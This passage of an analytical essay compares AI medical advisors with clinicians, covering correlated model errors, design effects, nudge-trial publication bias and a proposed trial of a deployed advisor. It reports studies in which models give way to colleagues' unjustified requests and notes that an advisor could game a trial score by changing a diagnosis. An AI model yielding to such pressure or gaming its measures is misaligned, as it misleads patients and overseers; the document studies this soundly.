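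Models differ from one another much more than these practices did. Peng and colleagues estimate a ρ of 0.64 on the same scale for the 19 models in SycoEval-EM. Part of that gap arises because their simulated patients were nearly identical, whereas real patients vary. Still, a patient's choice of model may matter more than their choice of practice.

### Errors that every copy shares

When many clinicians give advice, their individual changes largely cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors' prescribing rates drifts up or down by about 10 percentage points in a year, for unrelated reasons. The average rate would typically move by only:

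10 ÷ √1,000 = 0.3 points.

If one model advised all those patients, an update that moved its rate by 10 points would move the average by the full 10 points.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose doctors recommend a needless antibiotic in 30% of cases and their errors are independent. Two doctors would then both be wrong in 9% of cases. If a model always fails on the same 30% of cases, a second copy would give the same bad advice, so both would be wrong in 30% of cases. But if the model has a 30% chance of error on every case, a second copy would be as useful as a second doctor. A developer can find out which pattern applies by running the model on each case many times.

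Both patterns appear in Wang's audit experiment. When the partner asked for a lower estimate without giving a reason, Gemma 4 gave way in 38 of 38 runs. The GPT-6 and Claude models were less predictable, but their errors were concentrated in certain cases. When colleagues wanted a higher estimate, these models gave way at most 5% of the time in three of the six cases and 30% to 58% of the time in the other three. A developer can't send a letter to the worst copies of a model, but it can look for the situations that cause the most errors and focus on those.

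Consulting another company's model may help less than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Corrections to an AI advisor can spread as easily as errors. Many of the Ontario doctors probably never read their letter, but OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt for its users in one night. A company that builds its own product on the same model may use a different system prompt, so the correction would not reach that product. A harmful change can also spread this quickly, and if everyone receives it at once, researchers have no comparison group for detecting the harm.

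### What ten thousand decisions reveal

Trials of prescribers have to allow for the similarity between one clinician's decisions. If a doctor never gives antibiotics for bronchitis, the hundredth decision adds almost nothing to the first 99. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

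Here *m* is the number of decisions per clinician, and ρ is the similarity of one clinician's decisions. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information. For 100 clinicians who each make 100 decisions, with ρ = 0.05, the design effect is:

1 + (99 × 0.05) = 5.95

The 10,000 decisions therefore carry as much information as about 1,680 independent ones. The table shows the effect of collecting more decisions or recruiting more clinicians.

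| Clinicians | Decisions each | Total decisions | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.95 | 1,680 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50.95 | 1,960 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.45 | 6,900 |

Collecting ten times as many decisions from the same clinicians adds very little information. With 100 clinicians, the last column cannot exceed 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000. Spreading the original 10,000 decisions over ten times as many clinicians quadruples the information.

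The value of ρ varies between trials. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* cites a review of primary care trials in which the median was 0.045 and the highest was 0.28. In *Dipsticks and point-of-care Microscopy in Urinary Tract Infections in primary care*, a small pilot trial, values reached 0.44 and were highest for outcomes related to antibiotics.

In an experiment on models, each model is a cluster. Suppose a developer runs one model 10,000 times on a set of test cases, and it grants an unjustified request in 10% of the runs. The 95% interval for that model on those cases is only 9.4% to 10.6%. But the developer has studied only one cluster and can't tell from it how much clusters differ, so the next model's rate could be 1% or 50%.

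SycoEval-EM is more informative because it has 19 clusters of 75 conversations. The design effect needs ρ on the plain probability scale, whereas Peng and colleagues' 0.64 is on the log-odds scale. The models' published rates imply a ρ of about 0.45 on the plain scale, which gives a design effect of:

1 + (74 × 0.45) = 34.3

The 1,425 conversations therefore provide only about as much evidence about models in general as 40 independent ones would. Even that figure is too high, because it treats the 19 models as a random sample, and several came from the same company. The test cases are clusters too. SycoEval-EM has three, and running each a thousand times would not show how the models handle a fourth.

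### What experiments on models can and can't do

A clinical trial can't observe the same decision both with and without an intervention. If a doctor decides not to prescribe an antibiotic after reading a letter, nobody can know what that doctor would have done for the same patient without the letter. Trials therefore compare large groups.

With a model, researchers can save a conversation and continue it in different ways. Wang continued each of 432 opening answers with 15 different messages, producing 6,480 replies. One message was neutral: it expressed no disagreement and only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate. The partner's request for a higher figure made the GPT-6 and Claude models raise their estimates 21 percentage points more often than the neutral message did (interval 16 to 26). Differences between the opening answers can't explain this, because both messages followed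 the same ones.

The design also separated the effect of a hint from the effect of adding any extra sentence. Qwen3.8 gave way to the partner in 91% of trials when the partner simply disagreed, in 42% when the partner also made an irrelevant remark about a meeting room, and in 1% when the partner instead added a hint about a promotion. More than half of the fall from 91% to 1% therefore came from adding any extra sentence. Without the trials that included the irrelevant remark, we would have attributed the whole fall to the hint. A clinical trial could also send some doctors a letter with a meaningless extra line, but it would need thousands more doctors to measure the effect.

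Researchers can also test a harmful message on a model without risk to a patient. And they don't have to recruit doctors, who may decline to join a trial out of concern for their careers.

These experiments usually leave out what happens outside the conversation. Neither Wang's experiment nor SycoEval-EM included real users, who might leave or go to another advisor. Nobody in either experiment took a drug or became ill, whereas the INSPIRE trials could check whether patients stayed in hospital longer. Most experiments on models also end with the last reply, while Meeker and colleagues tracked clinicians for a year after their interventions ended. Wang tested only one version of each model, with one reasoning setting, so the results may not hold after the next update.

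### How far published effects travel

Even a trial with real people can be a poor guide to what a method will achieve elsewhere. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two US nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The units' trials covered 23 million people, and the researchers had access to every trial the units had run, including the failures.

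| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Relative increase | 33.4% | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges; for example, the academic studies used more face-to-face contact, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the typical group that received a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones.

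Selective publication exaggerates effects more when trials are small, because their estimates tend to reach statistical significance only when chance inflates them. Suppose a nudge truly raises vaccination by 2 points, and many teams run trials whose estimates have a standard error of 3 points. An estimate must exceed about 5.9 points (1.96 × 3) to be significant. If journals publish only the significant increases, the published average will be about 7.3 points, more than three times the true effect. If the trials are large enough to have a standard error of 0.5 points, the threshold is about 1 point, and the published average is almost exactly 2.

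Some of the academic results were also wrong. The three largest came from a Swedish supermarket study that compared sales when shoppers heard a message about organic bananas with sales the week before, not with those of a randomly chosen control group. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) found that removing this study reduced the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos accepted the lower figure but noted that it is still far above 1.4.

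A dispute over a larger collection of studies shows how much an average can depend on the correction for missing results. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. It reported moderate publication bias but kept 0.43 as its main result. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by combining several statistical models of how results go missing.

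| Type of nudge | Example | Average *d* before correction | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Comparison with others | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure | Defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance | Reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |

For health nudges, the average effect fell from 0.31 to 0.01. But the overall result is less negative than the paper's title suggests. The data fitted an average effect of zero and a non-zero average about equally well. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11, and the data favoured a non-zero average by about three to one.

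Individual nudges can still work when the average effect is near zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and obtained averages from −0.01 to 0.08. They stress that effects vary enormously between studies and name defaults as one of the few exceptions to their low expectations.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the corrections. Of the measured effects, 91% are positive. The models that bring the average down to about zero assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around that average, which implies that there were many harmful nudges whose results nobody published. The same data could arise if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. We can't tell from the results which explanation is right, so neither 0.43 nor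 zero is a safe forecast for a new nudge.

Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, report an average of 0.23 in studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance, leaving themselves less room to pick the best-looking result. They also describe a default that backfired, in which people given a preset colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than people who had to make their own.

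The prescribing trials seem less vulnerable to selective publication than nudge research in general. Many were large, and researchers published clear failures, such as the two Swiss feedback trials and the second English letter. But Xu and colleagues found signs that some small, disappointing trials of antibiotic feedback were missing from the literature. A health system planning a letter should therefore expect relative reductions of about 3% to 5%, as in the large English and Ontario trials, rather than the larger effects in some smaller ones.

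Selective reporting could easily be worse in experiments on models, because they are so cheap. A researcher can try 20 wordings of a reminder in an afternoon. If none of them has any effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Researchers can guard against this by reporting every wording they tried and testing the best one on new cases. To support a claim about models in general, they should also test that wording on models they didn't use to choose it.

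### A trial on a deployed advisor

A randomised trial with real users would fill some of these gaps. It could test a reminder, modelled on INSPIRE's prompt, that software adds only when the advisor's draft recommends an antibiotic that seems unnecessary. The advisor would then revise its draft before the user sees it.

| Part of the trial | Proposed design |
|---|---|
| Unit | The user, who stays in the same group throughout |
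| Arms | No added text, an irrelevant text of the same length, or the reminder |
| Main outcome | Share of users without a guideline reason for an antibiotic whom the advisor tells to get one |
| Second outcome | Share of those users who collect an antibiotic within 14 days |
| Balancing measure | Share of users with signs of pneumonia whom the advisor fails to send to a doctor |

One copy of a model doesn't learn from another's conversations, so the company can randomise individual users instead of groups. Randomising conversations would be a mistake, because a user who didn't get the answer they wanted could start a new conversation and be assigned to a different trial arm. If the advisor serves doctors, the trial should randomise clinics, since doctors who see the reminder's effects may change how they prescribe without it.

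The irrelevant text serves the same purpose as the remark about the meeting room. If the text reduces antibiotic advice as much as the reminder does, the reduction does not depend on the reminder's content.

The company should use only what users wrote before the advisor's first draft to decide who counts in the main outcome, so that the advisor can't improve its score by changing the diagnosis. Clinicians who don't know which group a user was in should grade a random sample of the answers. The second outcome needs pharmacy records and the user's consent, but it is the only one that would show whether users who were refused the drug get it elsewhere.

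The size of the trial depends on the change the company wants to detect. *Optimizing antibiotic prescribing for acutely ill children in primary care*, the plan for a trial in clinics, uses a standard formula for the number of people per group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the intervention, and the factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall in needless antibiotic advice from 10% to 8%, the trial needs about 3,200 eligible users per group. If it randomised clinics instead of users, with 50 eligible conversations per clinic and ρ = 0.05, the design effect would be 3.45, and each group would need about 11,000 conversations from roughly 220 clinics.

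A trial may need far more people to detect a change in the balancing measure than in the main outcome. Suppose the advisor fails to send 0.5% of users with signs of pneumonia to a doctor, and the company wants to detect a rise to 0.7%. By the same formula, it needs about 23,400 such users per group. Few clinical trials could recruit that many, but a trial of a popular advisor might do so within months. An independent committee should watch these results during the trial and have the power to stop it.

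Companies already run simpler versions of such trials, as OpenAI did before releasing its sycophantic 2025 update. But the trials have to measure the quality of the advice and what happens to the patient, not whether users like the model.

The result would still be evidence about only one model. The company could reuse the test conversations and trial software to repeat the trial with each new release. If the reminder worked in five successive models, the company would have five clusters of evidence. That is a small number, but the company would learn more about the sixth model from those five clusters than from another million conversations with the first model.
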